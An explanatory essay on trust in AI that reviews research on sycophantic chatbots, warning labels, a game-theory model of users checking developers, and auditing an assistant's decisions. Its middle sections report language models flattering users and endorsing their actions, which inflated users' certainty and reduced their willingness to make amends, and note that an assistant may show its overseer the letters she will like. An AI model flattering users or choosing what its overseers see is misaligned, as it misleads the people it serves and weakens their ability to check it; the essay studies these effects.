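Some critics think the phrase "trustworthy AI" does harm. Zanotti and colleagues report that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group, called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

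A more political objection is that the phrase shields companies. Loi and colleagues note that 24 of the group's 52 members represented business and five represented civil society, and that its draft guidelines never made clear whether people should trust the AI or those behind it. A company can exploit this vagueness by taking credit for a trustworthy product without saying what it will answer for. Knowles and Richards object that most writers value trust as a way to get people to adopt AI. Distrust then looks like an obstacle to remove, when it may be a correct judgement about the product.

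The phrase gives the public a standard to which they can hold companies. Dropping it would achieve little, since a company could print "safe" or "responsible" on the same badge. But this does not justify labels that companies award themselves. A label is informative if it names the body that tested the system and the use it was tested for, and if that body can withdraw the label.

### How agreement weakens checking

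*Caveat usor* (2023) argues that people can trust AI in at least one sense, by taking an unquestioning attitude to it. Someone who trusts in this way has stopped asking whether the system is doing its job. This attitude saves effort, and nobody could use many tools without it. The danger is that people may stop asking because a system agrees with them.

Researchers call a system sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

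In one experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and another to treat it as unreasonable. Compared with people who talked to the second version, those who talked to the first rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot's performance 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

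The experiment compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side, so it did not measure the effect of agreement relative to a neutral adviser. It is also impossible to say which participants were in the right. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in quarrels as the person forum readers had found at fault, and agreement again made them surer of themselves. One of these experiments also measured whether participants thought the adviser was objective, and the effect was stronger among those who did.

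Agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine someone trying to discover a rule. Let *p*(*h*) be how strongly she believes that the rule is *h*. She tells a chatbot her current guess, and it replies with an example *d* that fits the guess. She takes *d* as evidence about the real rule and updates her belief by Bayes' theorem:

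*p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ *p*(*d* | *h*′) *p*(*h*′).

If she guesses each rule with the probability she assigns to it, the denominator is also the probability that the chatbot will show her *d*. Averaging her new belief over all possible examples, weighted by their probabilities, then gives *p*(*h*) again. So such users get no closer to the truth on average, but each becomes surer of her own guess because she keeps seeing examples that fit it.

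Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them over three rounds with a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even, though many people suspect a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave examples chosen without regard to the guess | 29.5% |
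| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did worst, and it raised people's confidence about as much as the versions built to agree with them. Some differences are small enough to be chance, but the gap between the ordinary chatbot and the one with unrelated examples is too large to be chance. Praise seems to have mattered less than where the examples came from.

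The professor's month of routine drafts has the same weakness if the assistant bases each one on her old letters. She would learn more from a dozen messages that somebody else chose.

Warning people is an obvious remedy, and legislators have considered it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. Other participants were warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of them were also warned about harm to relationships and well-being. These warnings lowered moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in performance by 0.11, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

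Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because people who saw the fuller warnings felt slightly less in the right, by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2, which would be as large as the fall in trust. It is safer to conclude that a fall in trust does not establish that a warning has protected anyone.

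### A model of trusting and checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary game theory to study when users can safely check less. In such models, people copy strategies that have worked well for others, so those strategies spread. The paper defines trust as reduced checking, which is narrower than a willingness to be vulnerable but easier to observe.

A user and a developer interact over many rounds. The developer offers either safe or unsafe AI. Safe AI costs the developer more, but it pays a penalty if somebody uses its unsafe product. The user benefits from safe AI, but each check costs her something. The payoffs below are averages per round, calculated from numbers that Bashir and colleagues use: ten rounds, a benefit of 4 to each side, a safety cost of 0.5, a penalty of 0.1, and a loss of 0.8 to anyone who uses unsafe AI. The payoffs also depend on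 an assumed cost of 0.4 per check.

| User's strategy | User, if AI is safe | User, if AI is unsafe | Developer, if AI is safe | Developer, if AI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use it, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Check every round and stop using it when it is unsafe | 3.60 | −0.48 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| The same, but check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds | 3.81 | −0.48 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
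| The same, but check only a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds | 3.60 | −0.27 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

If users never check, a developer earns more by cutting corners (3.90) than by building safe AI (3.50). If users do check, a developer that cuts corners loses them after one round and earns only 0.39. But once all AI is safe, users who never check do best because they avoid the cost of checking. Checking then becomes rarer, and cutting corners becomes profitable again. In simulations with this low penalty, developers settled on safe AI when checking cost little. When a check cost 0.5, they alternated between safe and unsafe AI. When it cost 1, they built unsafe AI and users stopped using AI.

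A penalty of 1 would change the incentive, since unsafe AI would then earn 3.00 even from users who never check. Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everybody uses because it still does them some good, and safe AI that everybody uses. They conclude that the third requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks cheap enough that users make them at least occasionally.

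The model's equations support the point about penalties more firmly than the point about checks. Once all AI is safe and everybody uses it, a large enough penalty keeps it safe whatever checks cost, because unsafe developers in the model pay the penalty even if no user has checked. A real regulator would have to discover the violation before imposing a penalty. Cheap checks matter more for reaching this outcome than for maintaining it. If unsafe AI does more harm than good, a market can get stuck with unsafe products that nobody uses, however large the penalty, because a developer without users has nothing to gain by paying for safety.

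Another assumption of the model is that a check reveals the truth. A professor who asks a sycophantic assistant whether its refusals are fair makes the effort to check but may learn nothing.

### Who can check what

*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) distinguishes users from people subject to AI and from controllers, who develop, buy, assess or regulate it. As a user, the professor can check the assistant's conduct. She can send it difficult messages, insist on seeing refusals before they go out, and read a random sample of the letters it sent without her. The sample should be random because letters the assistant picks may be the ones she will like.

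The student can check one decision, and she knows things about it that nobody else does. But she cannot tell whether the assistant refuses students from some groups more often than others. That requires records of many decisions, which an auditor could compare. An auditor could also send the assistant the same difficult messages after each update. Knowles and Richards warn against examining only the AI component, because a biased component may do no harm if people correct for the bias, and a sound one can be part of an unfair system. The auditor should therefore examine the letters and the appeals as well as the model.

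Without legal powers, even a willing auditor cannot make a vendor reveal whether it has sold favourable treatment, as in the holiday example, or hand over records it would rather keep. Legal powers are also needed to penalise a vendor or force a system off the market. Regulators still depend on complaints because, as Loi and colleagues note, some unfair results are hard to predict before a system is in use.

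All this requires some people to remain suspicious. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, call the desirable attitude "watchful trust". They argue that conditional distrust can itself be valuable because it helps prevent misconduct, provided people have suitable channels for expressing it.

A university that judged its oversight by how much people trusted the assistant could easily go wrong. Making the assistant more flattering could raise the professor's trust, and publishing an honest list of its mistakes might lower the students' trust even while the university was correcting them. Trust is informative only when compared with quality, for instance by testing whether people trust a better version of the assistant more than a worse one. To find out whether the professor still checks her drafts, the university could, with her agreement, insert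 a few wrong refusals each term and count how many she catches before they reach a student.
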